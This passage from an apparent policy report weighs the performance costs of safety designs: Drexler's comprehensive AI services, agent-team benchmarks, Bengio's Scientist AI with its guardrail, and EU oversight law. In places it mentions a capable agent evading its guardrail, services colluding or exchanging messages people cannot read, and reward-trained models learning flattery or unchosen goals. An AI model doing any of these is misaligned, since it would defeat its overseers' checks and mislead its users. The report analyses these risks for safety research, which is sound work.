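Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) lets AI act but divides the work among many systems that each have a limited job, whereas tool AI keeps one general system and takes away its power to act. Drexler (2019) set out the CAIS model in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought that a unified agent was neither the easiest kind of advanced AI to build nor a particularly useful one, though discussions of advanced AI had mostly assumed a single agent that has every ability, pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more intelligent.

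### How limited services could add up to general intelligence

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In Drexler's standard example, translation, the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is finished. It may know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, because good translators need such knowledge. The limits apply to the job's duration, resources and output.

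No fixed set of services could cover every task, since people keep wanting new things done. Drexler therefore treats developing services as a service too. If a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres, one service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, another suggests designs, others build and test the system, and others monitor it in use and prepare upgrades. If AI can do all these steps, the collection of services can extend itself to any task. Drexler counts that ability as general intelligence, and says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS means in effect what "general" means in "artificial general intelligence".

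A collection of limited services could improve AI very quickly without any system having to rewrite itself, because the services that do AI research would produce better components for the next services. Developers can gather experience from every copy in use, train a new version centrally and test it before release. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, N cars that pool their experience collect a given amount of it in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training.

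Agents are optional products in this model. A client can order a system that plans and acts, such as a self-driving car, and the development services will supply one without needing an agent in charge of them.

### When a forecast becomes a restriction

CAIS is largely a forecast. Drexler argues that it describes how companies already develop AI, and that services can reach any level of ability in the same way. He argues that a unified agent would be harder to build, because one system would have to contain everything the services do, and that it would add little value, because the services could do whatever it could. He also recommends that developers keep to the model for safety. If he is right, the objection that this would make them less competitive fails, because the policy would not slow them down.

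However, Drexler did not rely on incentives alone. His report says that people will probably build unified agents unless someone actively prevents it, since many want to fulfil an old dream of building them and advanced services would make it easier. Preventing it would turn CAIS from a forecast into a restriction. CAIS would then reduce performance wherever a unified agent would do better than the services developers had to use instead. The loss is the difference in performance between the best system of any kind and the best system made of services.

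Drexler also lists ways to keep a service within its limits. Controlling what information a service learns from, or training it on a narrow range of tasks, causes a performance loss at the training stage. Resetting a service to a saved state after each job, so that it remembers nothing, causes a performance loss at deployment. That loss may be larger for stronger models, as Anthropic's card-game test of note-keeping suggested. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also takes place during training, but a developer who has kept the large model can recover the lost performance by switching back to it.

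### How the main cost moved from training to deployment

Training a separate system from scratch for every task would be the most expensive way to build services, because each system would lose the transfer that comes from training on many tasks. A model trained only on contracts, for example, would miss whatever it might have learned about reasoning from mathematics or programming.

Training a separate system for each task also wastes money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good system for one task costs 100 units to train from scratch, while a general model costs 900 units plus 1 for each task it is adapted to. The general model becomes cheaper at ten tasks, and for a thousand tasks it costs 1,900 units instead of 100,000. A developer on a fixed budget who had to train each system separately would end up with far weaker systems.

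In 2019 Drexler doubted that replacing one general agent with many services would lose much transfer of skills between tasks. He noted that researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games, and questioned why anyone would train one system both to drive and to make witty conversation. He expected broad ability to come from combining focused skills, each learned in depth.

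Drexler allowed a good deal of sharing between tasks in CAIS, and the idea that it requires separate training for every task comes from its critics. His report describes a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million weights, no more than a system for a single pair. Its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems. Drexler also expected a module for translating chemistry textbooks to draw on models trained on mathematics, with the boundaries between modules chosen for efficiency.

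A month after the report appeared, OpenAI presented GPT-2, and the field soon centred on foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Critics have since objected that the report neglected these models. Drexler has largely accepted the point about technology, and writes that language models diverged far from anything the report anticipated. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler argues that this makes services easier to produce, because a general model can readily be adapted to a narrow role, but concedes that it also weakens the argument that a unified agent would be harder to build, though not decisively.

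A developer who adopted CAIS today would probably train one base model and give copies of it different jobs. Very little transfer between tasks is lost, because every copy has been trained on all the data. The remaining cost comes mainly from dividing the work. Each handover takes time and computing, the receiving service has only the information in the message, and several copies may process the same documents. This is a deployment cost, since an unrestricted copy could do the whole job alone.

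The shared base model makes CAIS cheaper but weakens one of its safety arguments. Drexler expected services to check one another, and thought collusion would be difficult because they would differ in training, knowledge and roles. But copies of one model may share the same flaw. A developer who wants independent checks may have to train several base models, which would bring back some of the expense of separate training.

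### Which costs Shah, Ngo and Hanson have in mind

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that systems trained end to end usually outperform structured ones. End-to-end training adjusts a whole system at once according to its final result, while a structured approach builds the parts separately and connects them. In a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah says that end-to-end training has overtaken structured approaches in computer vision and language processing and seems to be doing so in robotics. He agrees with Drexler that services will come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing. But he expects a unified agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build it.

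Shah argues that services lose performance because they are trained separately, and a shared base model doesn't fix this. Copies of one model may have the same knowledge without having learned to work together. How much a developer loses depends on what the restriction forbids. Drexler accepts end-to-end reinforcement learning within a service. A developer could also recover part of the loss by training several services together and rewarding them for the joint result. But the services might then learn to exchange messages that people can't follow, and communication that people can read is one of the main safety advantages of CAIS.

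Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. This dilemma rests on several objections, which allege different losses.

One problem with replacing a general agent with limited services is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo gives the example of writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, which required keeping an overall impression of them in mind and revising it along the way. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. If the services share a base model, this loss in performance comes from how the model is deployed.

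Ngo also expects a disadvantage in training if people have to specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts connect. Ngo argues that people aren't clever enough to design the best internal structure, so a system that freely learns its own will outperform one that people designed. Ngo stresses that this isn't an argument against modular AI as such. The objection is similar to Shah's, and both still apply if the services share a base model.

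Foundation models have largely resolved another of Ngo's objections. Ngo argued that if many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to combine those faculties in one system that picks up new tasks quickly without retraining. Developers have built such systems and sold each one as many services. Ngo would reply that such a system is the kind of general AI people were worried about, rather than a service. That objection concerns the safety of CAIS, not its performance.

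The last difficulty is combining services for a task nobody has planned for. Ngo thinks the system coordinating them would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. That would make it much like the unified agent that CAIS was supposed to avoid. If a restriction limited this coordinating system too, the loss in performance could be far greater than the performance lost by passing messages among the services.

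Hanson, an economist, is often grouped with these critics but mostly agrees with Drexler. Hanson reads the objections as claims about "lumps", groups of tasks that are much more efficient to keep in one system than to split. Economists have long studied a similar question, whether a company should make a component or buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work must be closely coordinated with the company's main decisions or when a useful contract is hard to write. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and predictions that unregulated capitalism would produce a few giant firms have mostly failed. By analogy, Hanson expects large AI systems to keep a lot of internal structure.

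In these terms, splitting a lump mainly adds coordination, which is a deployment cost. But the analogy with companies is weaker for copies of a foundation model. People specialise partly because nobody can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering all at once, which Drexler also uses as an argument for services. The copies have already learned all three. They may still gain from working in parallel or checking one another, but not from dividing up the learning.

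Hanson also quotes Peter McCluskey, another commentator on the report, who worries about the time people would need to check each part of a divided task. In McCluskey's example, the checks delay a cure for cancer by hours or perhaps months. That delay comes from human review, however, and a developer could divide work among services without that review.

### What happens when agents share the work

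Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budgets the same and changing only how the agents were organised. This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also talk among themselves. The table gives average success rates and the change relative to the single agent.

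| Benchmark | Work tested | One agent | Best team | Change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Tasks of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% to +80.8% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% to +5.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% to +9.2% |
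| Terminal-Bench | System administration, security and machine learning | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70.0% to −39.1% |

Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change in performance was −0.3%, but this average obscures important differences among them. The financial tasks are easy to divide, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered too little.

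In PlanCraft each step depends on the one before. A single agent needed three moves to make a stone wall: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The budget was fixed, so exchanging messages left the team with less of it for thinking.

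An unrestricted developer may use teams too, so the +80.8% does not measure the effect of requiring developers to divide the work. If a developer could choose the best design for each benchmark, including a single agent, the average success rate would be 51.4%. If the developer had to use a team but could choose the best one, it would be 47.5%. On these benchmarks, a rule that all work must be divided would therefore lower the average success rate by 3.9 points, almost entirely because of PlanCraft. The estimate is rough because it chooses the best designs after seeing the results, and the two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

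Centralised teams lost context less often than single agents. They failed to use something they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents, apparently because the lead agent combined the team's work. But teams also introduced new errors, as agents misread messages or clashed over who should do what. These errors affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid teams.

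Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software benchmarks. If it holds generally, the performance lost by dividing work will grow as models improve, because single agents will pass the threshold on more tasks. But the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The term for this rule in their analysis is no longer significant once they allow for having only six benchmarks. The term that remains significant shows only that teams tend to do well where a single agent does well. WorkBench is also an exception to the rule, since a decentralised team did slightly better there than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time.

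### What a team costs in computing

Teams generally need more computing, though it is hard to say how much. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, while the teams took between 11.4 and 44.3. The number of turns T grew with the number of agents n roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

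Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%), but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token. By Leike's conversion, that is a performance tax of just over 200%. This figure should be treated with caution, because the paper also reports that all designs used the same number of reasoning tokens per trial (about 4,800), which is hard to reconcile with the difference in successes per token.

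Larger teams may make sense when the budget can grow with them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined teams of agents that build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though total use kept rising as teams grew beyond that size. Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed and put the practical limit at three or four agents.

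Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) shows how much better a team of agents can perform than a single agent when a company is willing to spend more. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directed helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, each with its own context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When asked to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the team found the answers by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

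This comparison did not control for token use. Anthropic found that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, although separate context windows let a team use more than a single agent could. Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and in mid-2025 it put most coding in that category. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement may be out of date.

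### Why agent teams are only partial evidence about services

The members of these teams are usually general agents. Kim and colleagues gave the agents in their main experiments the same model and tools, varying only their instructions. Anthropic's helpers were also general models, with no limits on where they could search. Such experiments measure the performance lost to coordination, but not the performance lost by keeping each member within a narrow job. For example, a service that may read only company filings cannot follow a promising lead into the news. It has to report back and wait for another service to take over.

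The closest thing to a test of weaker members is a small trial in which Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams of only strong models, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. But a weak general model is not a specialist, and a service trained thoroughly for one job might do that job better than a general agent, or equally well for much less money.

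Results from agent teams may also overstate how much performance is lost to coordination, because these teams often work out a new division of labour for every task. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question. In one case, after a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage, two helpers did the same research on current supply chains while a third investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021. The company reduced such mistakes by teaching the lead agent to give each helper a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. A developer of services could settle these things in advance, test them and reuse them thousands of times. To measure how much performance is lost under CAIS, researchers would have to compare one unrestricted agent with a well-designed set of services built on the same base model, with enforced limits on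 each service's information, memory and tools.

The loss would depend mostly on how large a job a single service may do. Drexler never said that every task must be split up. Making a wall in Minecraft is a short task with a clear end, so one service could do all of it, and the 70% loss in PlanCraft would not occur. But Ngo complained that the notion of a service was fuzzy. If an agent that works alone for a day on a software project still counts as a service, developers lose almost no performance under CAIS, but it also restricts them very little. If each service has to be small enough for a person to understand its task and check its output, the losses on closely connected work could be severe.

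## What is lost when an AI is trained only to predict and never rewarded for results?

Most versions of Tool AI and CAIS let developers reward a model for results during training, but Scientist AI does not. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want an AI that understands the world very well but has no preference about how events turn out, and they think rewarding results works against this. A model rewarded when people approve of its answers may learn to flatter them, and one rewarded for finishing tasks may pick up goals that nobody chose.

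*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed building such a system from a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave a more formal design and argued that it would be safe. The central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. LawZero is the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system.

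### From raw text to a guarded answer

Ordinary text mixes facts with mistakes, lies, jokes and opinions, and a language model learns to continue all of them. A procedure called contextualisation would rewrite each piece of training data as a statement the Predictor can safely treat as true. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results would still be stated as plain facts. Nearly everything else would become a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a true record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025.

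During training, a component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that might account for a record containing a claim, and one of these must be that the claim is true. The Predictor then estimates how probable that is, given everything else in the data. This gives it practice at judging whether a claim is true, which is a different skill from judging whether people would say it.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given a starting assumption and the evidence. The starting assumption, or prior, favours theories with short descriptions. Adding 10 bits to a theory makes it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before any evidence counts. Each theory then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. If P₀ is the prior and D is the dataset, the target for a statement y in context x is

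P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The posterior probability of harm averages over every theory that still has weight. Suppose two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well. Under one, an action has a 90% chance of causing harm, and under the other it has none. The posterior probability is then 45%, whereas an ordinary model might learn only one of the theories and output 90% or 0%.

Users reach the Predictor only through a scaffold, which sends it questions, checks each answer with a guardrail and decides whether to release it. The guardrail is the same Predictor, used to estimate how likely harm would be if the answer were released. Only the scaffold chooses actions, such as what to search for, and people can inspect how it makes those choices.

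### Which rewards the design forbids

The rule that most restricts developers is consequence-invariance. Informally, training may not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens, or would happen, once people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers may not even reward the Predictor for avoiding harm, because the guardrail handles that.

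The formal version uses symmetry. Some relabellings of the possible futures leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If training treats every Predictor exactly as it treats the relabelled one, it can't be pushing towards a particular one of those futures. The 2026 paper illustrates this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will move up, that becomes the true probability. Every such forecast is correct, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the Predictor from steering. To steer the number to 10 from anywhere below, the Predictor would have to announce a high chance of moving up both at 5 and at −5. But swapping up and down is one of the permitted relabellings, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry and announces 0.7 at 5 must announce 0.3 at −5, which pushes the number away from 10.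 The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that behaviour unchanged.

Consequence-invariance leaves a good deal of learning untouched, including learning about consequences.

| Training signal | May it shape the Predictor? |
|---|---|
| A user or rater approves of an answer | No |
| An action succeeds in a live environment, such as a completed sale | No |
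| Customers prefer one saved version to another in a trial | No |
| The Predictor gives a low probability to something the fixed data show to be true | Yes, as an error to correct |
| Other agents acted, and the data record what followed | Yes, as evidence |
| People observe the effects of the Predictor's own answers | Only as ordinary records in a later training run |
| The Explainer finds hidden facts that improve predictions of the fixed data | Yes |

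The third row follows from the rule on saved versions. It would inconvenience commercial developers because testing two versions on customers is a common way to improve a product.

Mathematics with known answers is a borderline case. A reward for matching an answer key doesn't depend on anything that happens after release, so it doesn't obviously break consequence-invariance. The usual form of reinforcement learning still fails another requirement, that the posterior be the training objective's only optimum, because a model that maximises reward has no incentive to report its uncertainty. But the Predictor can learn from the same answer key as data, and the Explainer can learn to propose reasoning that makes the right answer more probable. For such problems, Scientist AI gives up the usual form of reinforcement learning but can still use the information in the answer key. For skills that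 developers teach by letting a model act and scoring the results, such as negotiating with people, it also gives up much of the information, except what it can learn from records of other agents.

Withholding rewards for results is meant to limit the risk of training a dangerous Predictor. Under the main theorem in the 2026 paper, the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. A reward for results could make C very large because it might select for the coordinated behaviour that makes a Predictor dangerous. To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that can cause a mass harm only if the guardrail makes 10,000 separate mistakes. If each mistake had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability of all 10,000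 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers say the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that assumption would be unwise because one false belief in a neural network could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. Nobody can yet compute C or R directly.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The guardrail compares the log-odds of a harmful event if the scaffold releases an answer with the log-odds if it releases nothing. The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, a threshold the developer sets:

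ln[p(release)/(1 − p(release))] − ln[p(withhold)/(1 − p(withhold))] ≥ α.

With α = 1, the scaffold withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The example omits the chance of harm without the answer, which the rule also depends on. Apart from LawZero's 30%, the numbers below are invented.

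| Case | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, advice hard to find elsewhere | 1% | 30% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| Toxin, advice easy to find elsewhere | 28% | 30% | 0.10 | Release |
| Rare harm | 10 in a million | 30 in a million | 1.10 | Withhold |
| Common harm | 10% | 20% | 0.81 | Release |

The last two rows show an odd effect of using log-odds. The scaffold blocks an answer that raises the risk by 20 in a million but releases one that raises it by ten percentage points. This makes sense for rare catastrophes but much less for common, moderate harms, where a developer would probably want a lower α.

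Small rises also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the rises were additive, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold. To keep the total rise to 1, the developer would have to set α at 0.001. Bengio and colleagues mention dividing a risk budget this way but leave the details to future work. If developers do it, a service will have to withhold a larger share of its answers as it gains users. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true in a medical emergency. The 2026 paper leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

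### What each answer costs to run

Computing an exact posterior would require summing over an enormous number of possible explanations for every question. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training a neural network to approximate the posterior, so that the developer does most of the computation once, during training, and the network then answers quickly.

That is fair for a direct answer, but the design adds work at run time. The guardrail needs two estimates of harm, one for releasing the answer and one for withholding it, so a guarded answer takes at least three queries unless the scaffold can reuse an earlier estimate. For harder questions, the Explainer samples several sets of hidden statements, the Predictor judges each set, and the system averages the results. With ten sets of four statements, a query would take about 50 evaluations, counting the final answer each time, and a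 guarded answer would take about 150. These numbers are illustrative, and the design should be compared with reasoning models, which also do a lot of work before they answer. Some forecasts need a further step. If announcing a price forecast would move the market, the scaffold has to search for a forecast that stays correct once people have heard it.

The 2026 paper recommends wide safety margins when the Predictor approximates the posterior poorly, so a badly trained Predictor would also withhold more answers. Switching off the guardrail would restore those answers, but some of them would be wrong.

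### What the training would take

Besides rewards for results, developers would give up their existing data pipeline. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but provide no finished algorithm. Even the line between facts and claims is unsettled. LawZero gives the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as an example of a fact, yet also says that everything except measurements, program outputs and proofs counts as something someone said. Misclassifying a statement matters because the Predictor treats facts as certain. Contextualisation would also be a very large job. Tice and colleagues trained even their small models on 500 billion tokens of web text, and for Scientist AI some system would have to read and rewrite all of it.

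In principle, the rewriting loses nothing. The 2026 paper describes how to recover ordinary next-word predictions from a good enough Predictor by asking for the probability that a text's continuation starts with a given word. But a Predictor that could do this would already have learned as much as a language model, and it is an open question how much computing it would need to learn that much.

Developers would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, since a model that has learned to imitate people may have absorbed their goals. A developer with an expensive pretrained model could build on it only in experiments to test whether the approach helps.

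Approximating the posterior is also hard. The 2025 proposal compares the search for theories to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter. The explorer can measure the height of any spot but can't see other peaks, so may never find the highest. A Predictor that misses a good theory will be more confident than it should be. When the proposal appeared, researchers had tried its preferred methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

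Bengio and colleagues also expect their approach to make some training more efficient. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo could generate unlimited practice games from the rules. Similarly, a world model could generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine, so progress would be limited by computing power rather than the supply of data. The weak point of the comparison is that AlphaGo was given the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally done less well when the system has to learn the rules itself.

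Nobody has measured how much is lost in total by training this way, because nobody has reported a Scientist AI trained at near frontier scale. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and a study of existing open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, but no scores from a trained Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing for training and testing core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, still describes a system under construction by LawZero, which started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. A developer who wanted to switch today would therefore face a delay of unknown length before any other loss.

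### How much rewards for results add

Researchers have measured what rewards for results add to a model trained only to predict text. The best-known case comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained base model, rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% for the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (A later version of the paper gives 77.9%.) Using the most common answer across 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Some of the gain may come from learning to present an answer properly, which base models do badly.

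*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their reinforcement-trained versions to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Each model made many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a coding benchmark, one trained model solved 28.1% of problems at the first attempt, against 23.8% for its base model. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about half and the trained model 42.8%. Training had apparently made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, while narrowing the range of solutions it tried.

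If so, a developer who doesn't train a model with rewards for results can recover much of the lost performance by running the model more times on each problem. Suppose each attempt by DeepSeek's base model had an independent 15.6% chance of success. Eight attempts would include a correct one 1 − 0.844⁸ = 74% of the time, slightly more often than R1-Zero's single attempt succeeds. By Leike's conversion, the seven extra attempts are a performance tax of 700%. The real figure would be higher, because the 15.6% is an average over easy problems and others that the base model almost never solves. The developer also needs a way to pick out the correct attempt. Scientist AI may be unusually well suited to this, since its Predictor is designed solely to assess whether statements are true.

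Later studies disagree about whether base models keep up with models trained by reinforcement learning. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts. By contrast, Karan and Du used neither extra training nor an answer key in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sampled more slowly from base models, favouring answers to which the model assigned a high overall probability. Their method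 came close to the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics and sometimes beat them on coding.

For short problems with checkable answers, giving up rewards for results probably reduces performance a lot on a single attempt, but much less if the developer is willing to use more computing on each answer. The loss may be even smaller because the Predictor and the Explainer can learn from the same answer keys.

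Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%, and the model would need about 170 attempts on average. Repeating a task that often is impractical when each attempt takes hours, and another attempt can't undo a mistake such as sending the wrong email. Models can notice and repair their mistakes, but DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began rechecking its work during reinforcement learning. Training Scientist AI without reinforcement learning is therefore likely to reduce its performance most on long independent work, where these experiments provide the least evidence.

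### Training to act can weaken prediction

Some rewards make a model worse at the work Scientist AI is meant to do. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human feedback were worse than their base models at predicting the next word of ordinary documents. They attribute this to how a trained model builds its answer around phrases that recur whenever it gets the same prompt. This helps it write coherently but leaves it less open to other continuations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already noted that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions, and that post-training made the match much worse.

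Those models are old now, and predicting the next word differs from predicting whether a statement is true. The harm may also come specifically from rewarding approval. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on questions from a prediction market and rewarded it for forecasts close to what had happened. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model in general, and its probabilities were more reliable. The events had already taken place, so the forecasts could not influence them. This kind of training seems compatible with the aim of consequence-invariance, though perhaps not with every detail of the design, which suggests that a developer who only wants a good forecaster gives up fairly little.

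### Do agents get more ability from the same computing?

DeepSeek's figures offer some support for the view that a model loses performance if it is never rewarded for results. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million to train the base model. With less than 4% more computing, the single-attempt score on AIME rose by 55 points, and the same amount of extra pretraining seems very unlikely to have done that. The figures also fit Barak's view that prediction takes nearly all the computing.

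Gwern argues that agents learn better than tools partly because they can choose what to learn from. This part of the objection is weaker against Scientist AI, which keeps much of that freedom. In the 2025 proposal, the system suggests experiments based on how much each would reduce its uncertainty about competing theories, and people carry them out. The Predictor can calculate this from its own probabilities, without being rewarded for how an experiment turns out.

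In response to the charge that a non-agentic system would lose to its competitors, Bengio and colleagues point to the scaffold, which can search the web, run simulations and call other programs. A learned component may even choose these steps, provided that it is judged by whether predictions improve. The system could therefore gather information about as actively as an agent does, but this doesn't replace what a model learns from being scored on thousands of completed tasks. The 2026 paper leaves the design of a capable agent on top of the Predictor for later.

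### Replacing agents and guarding them

A developer's performance losses depend on what the Scientist AI is for. A company that sells one in place of an agent accepts all of them. The losses may be modest for forecasts, hypotheses or a second opinion on a diagnosis, but a customer who wants a large program written overnight would notice them at once.

Scientist AI can also guard an agent trained in the usual way, with rewards for results. The agent then keeps all its abilities, and the performance loss comes from deployment, because the guardrail has to check each action and will sometimes block a harmless one. If the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of calls, independently of one another, about 60% of tasks with 90 tool calls would have at least one false alarm. The delay may be only a few seconds if the agent can try another route, but it may last overnight if the agent has to wait for a person.

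In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer agent could find ways around it. If its training leaves the best Predictor a year behind the best agents, a developer who respects this condition has to hold back its newest agent until the Predictor catches up. The condition may be stricter than necessary for some actions, since it is often easier to check that a program deletes no files than to write the program. It seems about right for actions whose harm lies several steps ahead, which worry Bengio most.

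LawZero plans first to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail, which avoids most of the training cost and makes it much easier to keep pace with agents. But this gives up the main safety argument, because the existing model has learned from imitating people and perhaps also from rewards. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's staff of about 40 want to attach a guardrail to other companies' models, and that one of its vice-presidents would say only "maybe" about building an entirely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

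## What do laws on human oversight require developers to build?

Laws on human oversight require people to do the checking that a guardrail like LawZero's gives to a second AI. The cost depends mostly on how much those people must do. If a law requires only that someone can step in, one employee can monitor a system that handles thousands of cases, but if it requires a person to decide or approve each case, the company needs enough staff to review them all.

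### What the EU's AI Act requires of developers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets out the Act's main rules on human oversight, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI inside some products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. A stand-alone system of a listed type is exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk.

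The Act therefore sorts these systems by what people use them for, and hardly at all by how capable they are. A chatbot that plans holidays isn't high-risk even if it is built on the best model in the world, while a much simpler program that ranks job applicants usually is. Article 14 doesn't mention agents. An agent that writes a company's software will normally fall outside the rules, but they will normally apply if the company uses the same agent to screen job applicants.

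The duties in Article 14 apply to the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider is roughly what this report means by "developer", but it often isn't the company that trained the model. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is the provider of that tool, so it has to design the oversight.

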